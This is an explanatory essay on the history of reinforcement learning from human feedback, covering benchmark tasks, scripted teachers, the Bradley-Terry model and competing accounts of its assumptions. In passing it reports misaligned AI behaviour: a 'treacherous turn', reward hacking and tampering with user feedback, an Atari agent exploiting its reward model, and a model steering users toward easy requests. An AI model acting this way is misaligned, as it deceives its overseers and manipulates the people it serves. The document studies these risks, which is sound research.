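# How robot and game benchmarks shaped the assumptions of human feedback research

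## How preference learning works and how it was tested

Preference learning trains an AI system using judgments about which of two behaviours or answers is better. The labelers who make these judgments do not have to define "better" or be able to do the task themselves. For example, few people could control the joints of a simulated robot to make it do a backflip, but anyone can watch two short clips and say which comes closer to one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which one neural network learns to predict what labelers prefer and a second system is then trained to score well on those predictions. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as one of several stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

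Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form of preference learning to two groups who independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011. The version for large neural networks came six years later, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons between video clips. Such simulated robots and games come with a scoring rule in the software, so researchers could hide the rule from the learner, train it on comparisons alone, and then use the rule to measure how well it had done. Labelers of language models compare things like summaries of a news story or replies to a worried friend, and no such rule exists for how good a summary is or how tactful a reply is.

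### A walker and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

A two-legged figure that has to learn to walk makes a good example, and researchers have used it for years. The documentation for the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* specifies the current version exactly. The walker moves in a flat plane and has seven parts: a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. The policy receives 17 numbers, which give the height, angles and speeds of these parts, and returns six, the twisting forces (torques) at the six hinges, each between −1 and 1. One step covers 0.008 seconds of simulated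 time. The reward for a step is

$$\text{reward} = 1 \text{ (if upright)} + \text{forward speed} - 0.001 \times \text{sum of squared torques}$$

with speed in metres per second. "Upright" means that the torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 metres off the ground and leans by no more than one radian, about 57 degrees. A walker that moves at 2 metres per second with all six hinges at full force earns 1 + 2 − 0.006 = 2.994 on that step. If it keeps going for a whole episode of 1,000 steps, it collects about 2,994. If it falls, the episode normally ends there and the income stops.

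The formula has no term for walking itself, so a walker that hops or drags one leg gets practically the same reward as one with a graceful gait at the same speed. Researchers nevertheless call such a formula the true reward (or ground-truth reward), where "true" means only that the task's designers chose it as the standard. The designers can also make mistakes. Until version 5, the software gave the walker its bonus for being upright even on a step when it was not. The episode usually ended at that step, so the error added about one point.

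### The test beds

Most early research on preference learning used tasks that other researchers had built for ordinary reinforcement learning. The oldest of these tasks are video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and its reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next.

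The robots run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies in contact with the ground and with objects. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) put MuJoCo robots and Atari games behind a common programming interface, so that researchers could try the same algorithm on all of them. They also promised to give a task a new version number whenever they changed it, because results from before and after a change would not be comparable. The walker task shows why version numbers matter, since the walker's left foot had about twice the friction of its right in versions 2 to 4.

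*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more uniform set of MuJoCo tasks. In nearly all of them, the reward for each step is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so total scores range from 0 to 1,000 and are roughly comparable across tasks. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) covers manipulation rather than locomotion. In its 50 tasks, a simulated Sawyer robot arm works on a table top, for example opening drawers or pushing blocks. Each task has a hand-designed reward between 0 and 10, where 10 means the arm has completed the task. Researchers usually report the share of attempts that succeed, and *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised edition of the benchmark, keeps this measure. Researchers still use both suites regularly. *V-Simba* (2026) covers 18 Control Suite tasks, and *METTA* (2026) includes experiments on three families of Meta-World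 tasks.

Designers chose and adjusted these tasks so that learning agents could solve them. Tassa and colleagues ran several agents on every task and revised the design until the agents could no longer exploit faults in the physics and at least one of them solved the task in the intended way. They put tasks that no agent could solve in a separate set. Yu and colleagues likewise shaped each reward so that existing algorithms could learn each task individually. A researcher who tries preference learning on such a task therefore knows beforehand, unlike someone who wants a robot to scramble an egg, that a workable reward function exists and that a policy trained on it will do roughly what the designers wanted.

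### The training loop

In preference learning, the agent never sees the true reward. It learns from a substitute that the software builds from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' version of the loop works as follows.

1. The policy acts. At first its parameters are random and the walker thrashes about. The software records what happens.
2. The software cuts pairs of segments from the recordings and shows them to a labeler. A segment is a clip of one to two seconds. The labeler picks the better one, declares a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the software discards the pair.
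3. The software fits a reward model to all the answers so far. The reward model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Fitting means adjusting the network until its numbers, summed over each segment, tend to come out higher for the segments that the labeler preferred.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with the reward model's numbers in the place of the true reward. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and the loop returns to its beginning.

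In practice these steps run at the same time, and the labeler does not have to keep pace with the agent. The reward model is needed because an agent may require thousands of hours of simulated experience, and nobody could judge every moment of it. Christiano and colleagues collected judgments on less than one per cent of their agents' interactions with the environment and used the reward model to score the rest.

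Repeating the cycle also matters, because a reward model fitted only to clips of thrashing has no data on walking, so its scores for walking are guesses. Researchers call it online feedback when comparisons of the policy's current behavior are collected throughout training. The reward then changes while the policy is learning from it, and the training algorithm has to tolerate those changes.

Researchers often replace the human labeler in the second step with a scripted teacher, also called a synthetic oracle. This program adds up the true reward over each segment, a sum called the partial return, and picks the segment with the larger one. A scripted teacher responds immediately and costs almost nothing, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times overnight when a single run would take paid labelers hours.

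Researchers also use the true reward to grade the trained agent. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning with tasks from the Control Suite and Meta-World, divides the average total reward of an agent that learned from preferences by that of an agent that learned directly from the true reward. If a walker trained on preferences collects 2,400 and one trained on the true reward collects 3,000, preference learning scores 0.8. For the robot arm, *B-Pref* uses the success rate. In such experiments the same formula produces the labels and grades the result, so a high score means that the learner has recovered the formula from the labels. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it involves no human judgment.

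### From rewards to choices

The third step needs a rule that connects the numbers of the reward model with the choices of a labeler. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on a similar idea: the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the summed rewards of segments A and B. The probability that the labeler prefers A is then

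$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two segments' total rewards matters, so adding 100 to both totals changes nothing. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot show how good a behaviour is in absolute terms.

Suppose that segment A has a true reward sum of 3 and segment B has a sum of 2. A scripted teacher picks A every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, because the sums differ by 1. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeler answers one question in ten at random, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%.

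The correction hardly matters here, but it does when the gap between the sums is wide. With sums of 12 and 2, the plain formula gives A a 99.995% chance of being chosen, while the correction limits it to 95%. People press the wrong key now and then, even when the better clip is obvious. Without the correction, each slip would count as nearly impossible, and training would distort the reward model to fit it.

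The labeler's noise level in the formula depends on the units of the reward. Lee and colleagues make this explicit by multiplying both sums by a rationality constant, β. At β = 0, the labeler chooses at random. When the sums are 3 for A and 2 for the other segment, the labeler chooses A 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. As β approaches infinity, the labeler becomes the scripted teacher. The same β can therefore describe quite different levels of noise on different benchmarks, because over 50 steps two segments can differ by at most 50 points on a typical Control Suite task and by as many as 500 in Meta-World.

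To fit the reward model, the software minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a set of comparisons this is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

where $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the labeler chose A, the other way round if the labeler chose B, and both are one half for a tie. In words, the loss is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the answer that the labeler in fact gave. Take a reward model whose current sums for the two segments are 3 and 2, and leave the correction for carelessness aside. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push almost three times as strong, since the answer was a surprise.

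The labeler compares whole clips without marking which moments were good, so each answer concerns only the two clips' summed rewards. The network has to learn from many overlapping comparisons to credit, for instance, the push-off of the foot but not the stumble afterwards.

Noise in the answers fixes the scale of the learned reward. If labelers shown the same pair split 73 to 27, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two sums is about 1. The formula is meant for uncertain judges, but it is mostly used with scripted teachers, which always give the same answer for the same pair. The software can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gap from 1 to 5 to 10, until it meets whatever limits the researchers have put on the network. The resulting scale reflects those limits, which is harmless for ranking segments.

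### The same loop with a language model

Preference learning for language models has the same parts, though most of them differ in form. The policy is the language model itself, which has already learned to write by predicting large amounts of text and so does not start with random behavior. The environment is just a collection of prompts. The software draws one, the model writes an answer, and the episode ends. Lambert points out that the standard set-up has no state transitions, since the answer does not determine the next prompt the way a walker's step determines where its foot lands. A labeler compares two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model takes the prompt and an answer and returns one score for the whole answer. The Bradley-Terry formula is unchanged, except that the scores of two answers replace the sums over two segments. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes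 high-scoring answers more likely. No true reward is available, so nobody can look up whether the preferred answer really was worth 3 and the other 2.

### Three assumptions

The experiments on robots and games rested on three assumptions, which are easier to see once the loop is laid out.

One assumption is that a correct answer exists and the researchers know it. On a benchmark, a formula determines which of two segments is better and how good the finished policy is. The training loop can use comparisons from any source, so it does not need a known answer, but scripted teachers and numerical grades do. Without them, an experimenter has to ask people whether the result is good.

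Another assumption is that labelers judge rationally. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the labeler in the standard formulation as an oracle, a source that the agent can query for information about the reward. In the strict version, used for the scripted teacher, the oracle always prefers the segment with the larger total reward. The Bradley-Terry model allows for errors, which are more likely when the segments' totals are close, but it assumes that these errors are not systematic. A labeler who consistently favours whatever looks impressive, or who overlooks a fault that only an expert would notice, does not fit the model. The allowance for one random answer in ten does not help, because such a labeler is not answering at random.

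The last assumption is that the environment stays fixed. Gravity in MuJoCo and the rules of an Atari game do not change during training, and neither does the scoring rule. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward functions that people usually use to specify a task as "stationary". The reward model changes as comparisons come in, but the target it is learning to match does not. Applied to people, the assumption means that labelers want the same thing throughout training, and that nothing the policy does changes what they want or how they judge.

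## Three accounts of where the assumptions came from

When the task was to make a simulated walker walk, it was reasonable to assume a known correct answer, rational labelers and a fixed environment. These assumptions are much harder to defend in language-model training, and researchers disagree about how they got there. Some hold that language-model researchers adopted the hidden premises along with the engineering methods they borrowed. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments, describes the method as a first step whose limits he knew about. Others trace the assumptions to theories of choice that psychologists and economists developed decades before anyone trained a simulated robot.

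### Inherited from control

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, begin with the mathematics that trains the policy. It comes from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other physical systems. A control engineer can usually write down what success means, for example the lowest energy use over a run, and a cost function of that kind has a best solution. Reinforcement learning grew out of this work, and it still rests on the Bellman equation of the 1950s:

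$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from situation $s$ onward. It equals the reward $r$ for the best available action plus the values of the possible next situations $s'$, each weighted by its probability $p$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Neither $r$ nor $p$ changes over time, and the proofs that reinforcement learning finds good policies depend on this.

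Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF kept the same optimisation methods when it moved from control to language, although the conditions that justify those methods no longer held. People's preferences drift, and the way a screen displays two options affects which one they pick. Judging many examples in a row may also change a labeler's preferences, but training treats every judgment as independent. Lambert and colleagues call what remains from the earlier setting "vestigial assumptions", which can become blind spots.

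They sort these leftover premises into two kinds. They call a premise an assumption if it is explicit and some theoretical literature accepts and defends it. A presumption is an implicit premise of common practice, which researchers act on but may not have argued for.

Lambert and colleagues list four assumptions: human preferences and goals exist; all of them can be quantified and measured; a higher reward score corresponds to better behaviour; and reward-maximisation problems have optimal solutions. They find the first in Aristotle's *Topics*. They trace the second to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to consider how probable a good or an evil is as well as how great. They then follow it through Jeremy Bentham's scheme for weighing pleasures and pains to Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* of 1931. The other two belong to reinforcement learning and control.

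The six presumptions are closer to daily work with language models:

1. A finite amount of data is enough to reach optimal solutions in complex environments.
2. A reward function remains a good target even though users' preferences shift with time and context.
3. Comparisons between pairs are an adequate basis for representing human values.
4. A single model can represent many users by combining their preferences.
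5. The only preferences in the trained model are those in the comparison data.
6. The process draws on all users' preferences uniformly.

The fifth shows why the distinction is useful. Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, including its opinions and prejudices. Few researchers would defend the claim that none of this affects the scores, but anyone who checks only the comparison data is acting as if the claim were true.

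The move from robots to language does not explain all ten presumptions. Any attempt to train a machine on what people want has to assume that people want things, whether or not researchers started with robots. The fourth presumption, about combining many people's preferences, hardly arises with a scripted teacher, which has only one formula, so the benchmarks omitted this problem rather than passing on a wrong answer to it. The paper's evidence is also historical. Lambert and colleagues reconstruct which field each idea came from, but they do not compare systems trained with and without a given assumption. Mostly they turn the presumptions into questions for developers, such as whether disagreement among labelers is noise or information. They note that in published work reward models agree with human judgments only about 60 to 75% of the time, which is compatible with either answer.

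Lambert has since reworked this history for a chapter of his textbook. He keeps the central point that most reward functions have an explicit optimal behaviour and models of human preferences do not, but he drops the numbered assumptions and presumptions. He instead describes RLHF as combining three areas: the study of preferences in philosophy, psychology and economics; optimal control and reinforcement learning; and deep learning. He also observes that developers now mostly use RLHF to improve performance on specific skills and rarely measure how well a model matches particular values.

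Another chapter of the book makes the inheritance look less complete. Lambert compares standard reinforcement learning with RLHF for language models and finds differences almost everywhere, from the single-answer episodes to a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. He concludes that the implementation is "very distinct from traditional RL". Developers who changed so much cannot have copied the set-up blindly, but they could have made all these changes without asking whether a single number can represent what people want.

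In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert still says that the field came to treat costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are different kinds of thing. Costs are physical quantities that an engineer can measure. Rewards are a signal that psychologists described and that is convenient to maximise in reinforcement learning. Preferences are human and unstable, and may not reduce to a number. Treating preferences as rewards made the problem tractable, but he calls it the root cause of many of the biases in RLHF.

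### A simplification made on purpose

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, describes a history in which the limits were acknowledged from the start. He writes that he has held the same view since 2015 of how to align AI systems, or make them do what people want. In that view, the simplest plausible strategy is for people to evaluate an AI's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then to train the AI to produce actions that score well. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps to prove unworkable, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate and partly because of the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to detect or correct.

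According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, and they had no interest in the deeper difficulties as long as they believed that. The more ambitious methods that he hoped would overcome those difficulties also needed expensive feedback. In iterated amplification, for instance, people judge hard tasks with the help of AI systems trained on easier ones. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. So someone first had to show that a neural network could learn from a practical number of human judgments.

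Christiano also argues that if nobody has built RLHF, the claim that it would fail to solve some speculative problem is unpersuasive, because the audience has seen neither the solution nor the problem. A working system lets researchers find out which of the predicted failures occur. He thinks that people concerned with AI safety put too much weight on weak theoretical arguments, and that experiments can correct this.

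Critics have objected that RLHF hides problems because it trains away whatever looks bad to a labeler, leaving both good behaviour and behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF. He says they can also use RLHF to study the labeler's fallibility, by training a model on a weak overseer's judgments and having a stronger overseer inspect the results. This produces realistic examples of a model misleading the person who judges it.

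A second objection is that RLHF makes AI more useful and so speeds up dangerous progress. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. A commenter answered that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra investment of around $10 billion. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He took more seriously a third objection, that a first step towards learning from human evaluations is worth little if the approach can never work for advanced systems. He agreed that this follows, but thought the case that the approach can never work was weak, since almost all the arguments apply only to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond.

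Christiano wrote this about six years after the experiments, in answer to critics, so it matters what researchers were saying at the time. The most useful document is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which appeared the year after the experiments and proposed a research programme built on learned rewards. It shares three authors with the 2017 paper. Its opening paragraphs already discuss the known answer, noting that games have a score but that answering emails or running a business comes with no reward function.

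They state two assumptions of their own, that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Judging whether a yes-or-no answer is right can be as hard as giving it, but they expect evaluation to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. For results that people cannot judge unaided, they suggest using AI assistants trained on narrower tasks. Someone judging a machine-written fantasy novel might have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up.

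Leike and colleagues also listed five challenges:

1. People may not be able to afford enough feedback to teach the right reward.
2. A reward model is reliable only for situations like those in its training data, yet it has to score behaviour that the agent has never tried.
3. The agent may hack the reward. It can exploit an error in the reward model, or it can tamper with the process that produces the reward, including the user's feedback.
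4. Some outcomes are unacceptable even once. Researchers can restart a simulation after any disaster, but a robot that has injured someone gets no second attempt.
5. The agent may behave badly even with the right reward, because its training stalled or it explored too little.

They already had an example of the third. In an Atari experiment from the same year, researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its score in the game plummeted. Leike and colleagues called such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. The experimenters could see it so clearly only because the game had a separate score.

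This is good evidence that people close to the 2017 work knew about some of the limits, but the coverage is uneven. Leike and colleagues discuss the missing true reward and labelers who cannot judge a result, and they remark that people are poor at training agents by giving numerical rewards. None of their five challenges is about a user whose wishes change over time, though the agent that tampers with feedback comes closest. They also set aside what they call the "preference payload", meaning whose preferences an AI should follow and how to combine them when people disagree. They claim their method is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people supply enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues quote this passage and conclude that any organisation that builds a product with RLHF has to answer those questions itself. People who later apply the method can still overlook a limit that researchers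 stated in 2018.

### Older than the robots

The Bradley-Terry formula has no particular connection with control or robots. Christiano and colleagues said so in 2017, citing Bradley and Terry's statistical work, chess ratings, and a rule named after the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. If the assumption that labelers are rational came with the formula, its history starts in the social sciences.

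This account draws on economics and psychology. Economists took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern the idea that a number can represent how much a person wants something. Their theorem, published in the 1940s, concerns choices between gambles. It assumes that a person can rank any two options (completeness) and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A (transitivity). It also assumes that small changes in probability don't make preferences jump (continuity), and that mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't reverse their order (independence). Someone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the average value of a utility function. Psychologists watched people choose differently when offered the same options twice. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) contrasts economics with psychology, which treats choices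 as probabilistic and dependent on the alternatives on offer.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, show how the psychologists' version leads to the formula in robotics. Luce's choice axiom of 1959 implies that each option $o$ has some positive desirability $v(o)$, and that a person picks it with probability

$$P(o) = \frac{v(o)}{\sum_{o'} v(o')}$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. If three options have desirabilities 6, 3 and 1, people choose them 60, 30 and 10% of the time. Take the last one away and the shares become 67 and 33%. The first option is still twice as popular as the second, because under the axiom the presence of a third option never affects the ratio between two others.

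The next step is to suppose that desirability grows exponentially with an underlying reward, so that $v(o) = e^{R(o)}$. This gives the Luce-Shepard rule:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{R(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{R(o')}}$$

With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. When the options are all the paths a person or robot could take, roboticists call it the Boltzmann model, after a physics distribution with the same form. They call the person it describes "noisily rational".

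The formula is a strong assumption even for simple pairs. If a labeler prefers answer A to B three times out of four, and B to C equally often, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The odds for A over C must then be 9 to 1, which means the labeler prefers A 90% of the time. A labeler who judges the first two comparisons by accuracy and the third by politeness can easily break this rule.

Critics found a different weakness as early as 1960. If two equally good paths lead round an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, the formula gives each a 50% chance. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the predicted chance of going left to 25%, although the left-hand path has not changed. In a study by Bobu and colleagues, people went left much more often than the formula predicted. This problem affects systems that learn by watching people choose among many possible actions, but does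 not directly affect a labeler who compares two clips.

The formula has some support as a description of people. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions its use in explaining how people bet and what they look at in advertisements. It also reports a justification from the theory of limited reasoning, which considers a person who starts out indifferent between several actions and can put only limited effort into finding the best one. Under certain conditions, this person does best by choosing according to the formula, with the rationality constant β representing the available effort.

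Part of the route into RLHF ran through inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function by watching someone act. The method needs a theory of how rewards turn into behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the Boltzmann model as one of the most common:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

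$Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The algorithm looks for a reward function that, under the theory, would make the observed actions likely. Researchers then applied the same idea to people's statements about which of two behaviours they prefer. Christiano and colleagues suggested that their work could count as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward. In their version, the human can only state preferences.

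The 2017 paper also cites the statistics and the psychology directly, so this was not the only channel. Leike and colleagues had some reservations about inverse reinforcement learning. They pointed out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. They also thought demonstration was an odd way to communicate, because a person who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so instead of making it for several days while the machine watches. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues found that the literature on RLHF hardly mentioned inverse reinforcement learning.

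Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, build the most thorough case that this ancestry is where the trouble lies. Their target is a cluster of views that they call "preferentist", which they state as four theses:

1. People act more or less so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
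3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. It is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

They say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these, and they count RLHF among them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the first thesis partly because people's errors are not random. People respond to how a question is framed, and they fear a loss more than they value an equal gain. Adding a list of known biases to the formula helps only as far as the list is complete. Trying to learn the biases from behaviour raises a worse problem, because someone who pursues a goal imperfectly can behave exactly like someone who has the opposite goal but acts against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention.

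They also doubt that reward is the right thing to look for. A person choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. A single scale cannot represent that judgment. A preference also doesn't include the reason behind it. One labeler may pick the shorter of two answers because they like brevity, and another because they noticed a mistake in the longer one. Their choices look the same in the data, but they could disagree about the next pair.

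Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward function is adequate for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework. They put the judgments in the robot experiments and those in early language-model training in the same category, since in both cases people judged how well a behaviour served a particular purpose. In their view, a reward function stops being adequate when a system acts for one person across many situations and over a long time, not when the method moves from robots to language. A system that maximised reward across all its conversations would have an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

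*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and adds that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging, even in work that aims to respect a plurality of values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a philosophical argument and say they do not aim to settle any one thesis decisively. They also call the assumption of rational choice "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. A formula can be wrong about people in general and still be good enough to pick the better of two summaries. The argument does, however, explain why benchmark experiments might have concealed the fault, since a scripted teacher fits the theory of rational choice by construction.

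### What would tell them apart

The accounts can all be partly right, because the three assumptions may have different origins. The assumption of a known answer came from the benchmarks, and the assumption of a rational labeler came from psychology and economics. The assumption of a fixed environment came from both the unchanging probabilities of control theory and the economist's picture of a person with settled preferences. But the accounts' implications differ on four points that later evidence can address.

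The accounts differ in part on whether researchers checked the assumptions at the start. If researchers inherited the assumptions without noticing, the early papers should use the benchmark's reward without comment, and objections should appear only after the move to language. If they simplified on purpose, the same papers should state the limits and include experiments with real people and with tasks that have no score. The 2018 list of challenges favours this account, at least for the assumption of a known answer. If the assumptions came from rational choice theory, early researchers should have adjusted only details of the choice model, such as how often a labeler makes mistakes, and never asked whether a reward function was the right description of what people want.

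The accounts also differ on whether scripted teachers mislead. If Christiano is right that the early work was mainly meant to show that a practical amount of feedback is enough, experiments with people should give broadly similar results, perhaps with somewhat more feedback. If the inheritance account is right, some algorithms that researchers selected for their success with scripted teachers should lose their advantage with people. If the fault lies in the theory of choice, adding random errors to a scripted teacher should not make it a good substitute for a person, because people's errors follow patterns.

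Third, the accounts disagree about what carried over to language models. If the assumptions were inherited, some parts of the method should have survived after losing the purpose they served in control. If they were deliberate simplifications, developers should have replaced parts as they failed and added protection against the failures they had predicted. If the older theory matters most, the choice formula should outlast the other parts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to direct preference optimisation, a later method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but still assumes that a reward function describes people's preferences well.

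The last point, whether each assumption did harm in language models, is the hardest to settle, because a false assumption may do no harm. Evidence for the inheritance account would be a failure that disappears when developers drop one assumption and change nothing else. Christiano's account implies that the serious failures are of the kinds he expected, such as answers that labelers cannot judge, and that any other method of learning from human evaluations would have them too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument implies that neither a better training algorithm nor more comparisons will remove the harm, but that it should shrink when developers collect something richer than a bare preference, such as a judgment of whether an answer meets an agreed standard.

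## What the first experiments on robots and games assumed and checked

Researchers first used preference learning for robots that had no reward function. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) dealt with swarms, in which many small robots act together. Swarms are hard to simulate because the computation required grows faster than the number of robots, and simulated results are inaccurate because manufacturing leaves real robots slightly different from one another. The robot instead shows a behaviour to an expert, who ranks it against earlier attempts, and the software uses the rankings to choose what the robot tries next. The paper tested this method on a single robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots.

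### Simulated experts and real trainers

The next experiments again used problems with known answers. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to reduce the number of rankings an expert has to give. They still had swarms in mind, where the goal is for the whole group and nobody can say what reward a single robot should get, but they tested on two standard problems. In mountain car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a steep hill. In a simulated cancer treatment, the agent chooses drug doses over twelve months.

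They replaced the expert with a rule, "for the sake of reproducibility". In the cancer task, the rule ranked one treatment above another if it ended with a smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. The same sum then measured how good the learned treatment was. After about 15 rankings, the agent did as well as one that had learned from an expert's demonstration.

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, built a simulated expert that matched the learner's theory of experts exactly. The theory is that an expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers the clip that comes closer to it. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the average distances of two clips from the ideal behaviour, the expert prefers A with probability

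$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With $\sigma = 1$, the value they used, the expert picks a clip that is closer by one unit 84% of the time and one that is closer by two units 98% of the time. Wilson and colleagues wrote a near-optimal policy by hand for each of four tasks, among them balancing a pole and riding a bicycle, and had a program answer by this formula. The learner recovered the target policy in all four.

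The result shows that the inference works if the theory of the expert is true. The choice of questions can also matter a great deal, since 50 well-chosen comparisons on mountain car achieved what took more than 500 random ones. But the experiment did not test what happens when the learner is wrong about how its teacher makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues later wrote that it was unclear whether the method could work with real human feedback.

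In their next paper, *Interactive Robot Education*, the swarm researchers Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a human expert train a small physical robot to drive up to a second, stationary one whose lights were on. After each attempt, the expert triggered the robot's front sensors if the attempt was better than the best so far and its back sensors if it was worse. In all five training runs, the robot had learned to reach its target after five judgments.

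The experts were the authors themselves, and they made mistakes. In one run, the third judgment favoured an attempt that had spent much less time at the target. The learned scores then ranked having nothing in sight above every other state, until the next judgment corrected them. Akrour and colleagues had allowed for such mistakes in their noise model. When the difference in value between two attempts exceeds a threshold, the expert always answers correctly. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls linearly to one half as the difference shrinks. They let the threshold vary between judgments, partly because the task, the expert's understanding of it or the expert's preferences might change over time. Their model therefore treats a change of mind as extra noise, and the learner still fits a single set of values to all the answers, old and new.

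In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) also ran a simulation in which a program played the expert and answered according to the same noise model. The expert's error rate depended on the learner, which the noise model alone does not suggest. A learner that underestimated the expert's competence improved slowly, so it kept presenting poor attempts that were hard to tell apart, and the expert made more mistakes than it did with a learner that assumed fewer errors. The researchers called this a cumulative advantage or disadvantage. They remarked that judging is hardest at the beginning, when everything looks equally bad, and at the end, when everything looks good. They also taught a 58-centimetre humanoid robot to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons when the task had 13 possible states and 24 when it had 20, but they do not say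 who made the comparisons.

Other researchers had used real trainers for years and were already debating what a human judgment measures. In TAMER (2009), a person watches the agent and rewards it directly. The software spreads each reward over the last few actions, because people take a moment to react. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that TAMER treats the reward as an estimate of how good an action is, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards. COACH (2017) treats it as a judgment relative to the agent's current policy, so a clumsy step forward may earn praise if the agent is just learning to walk but not if it already walks well.

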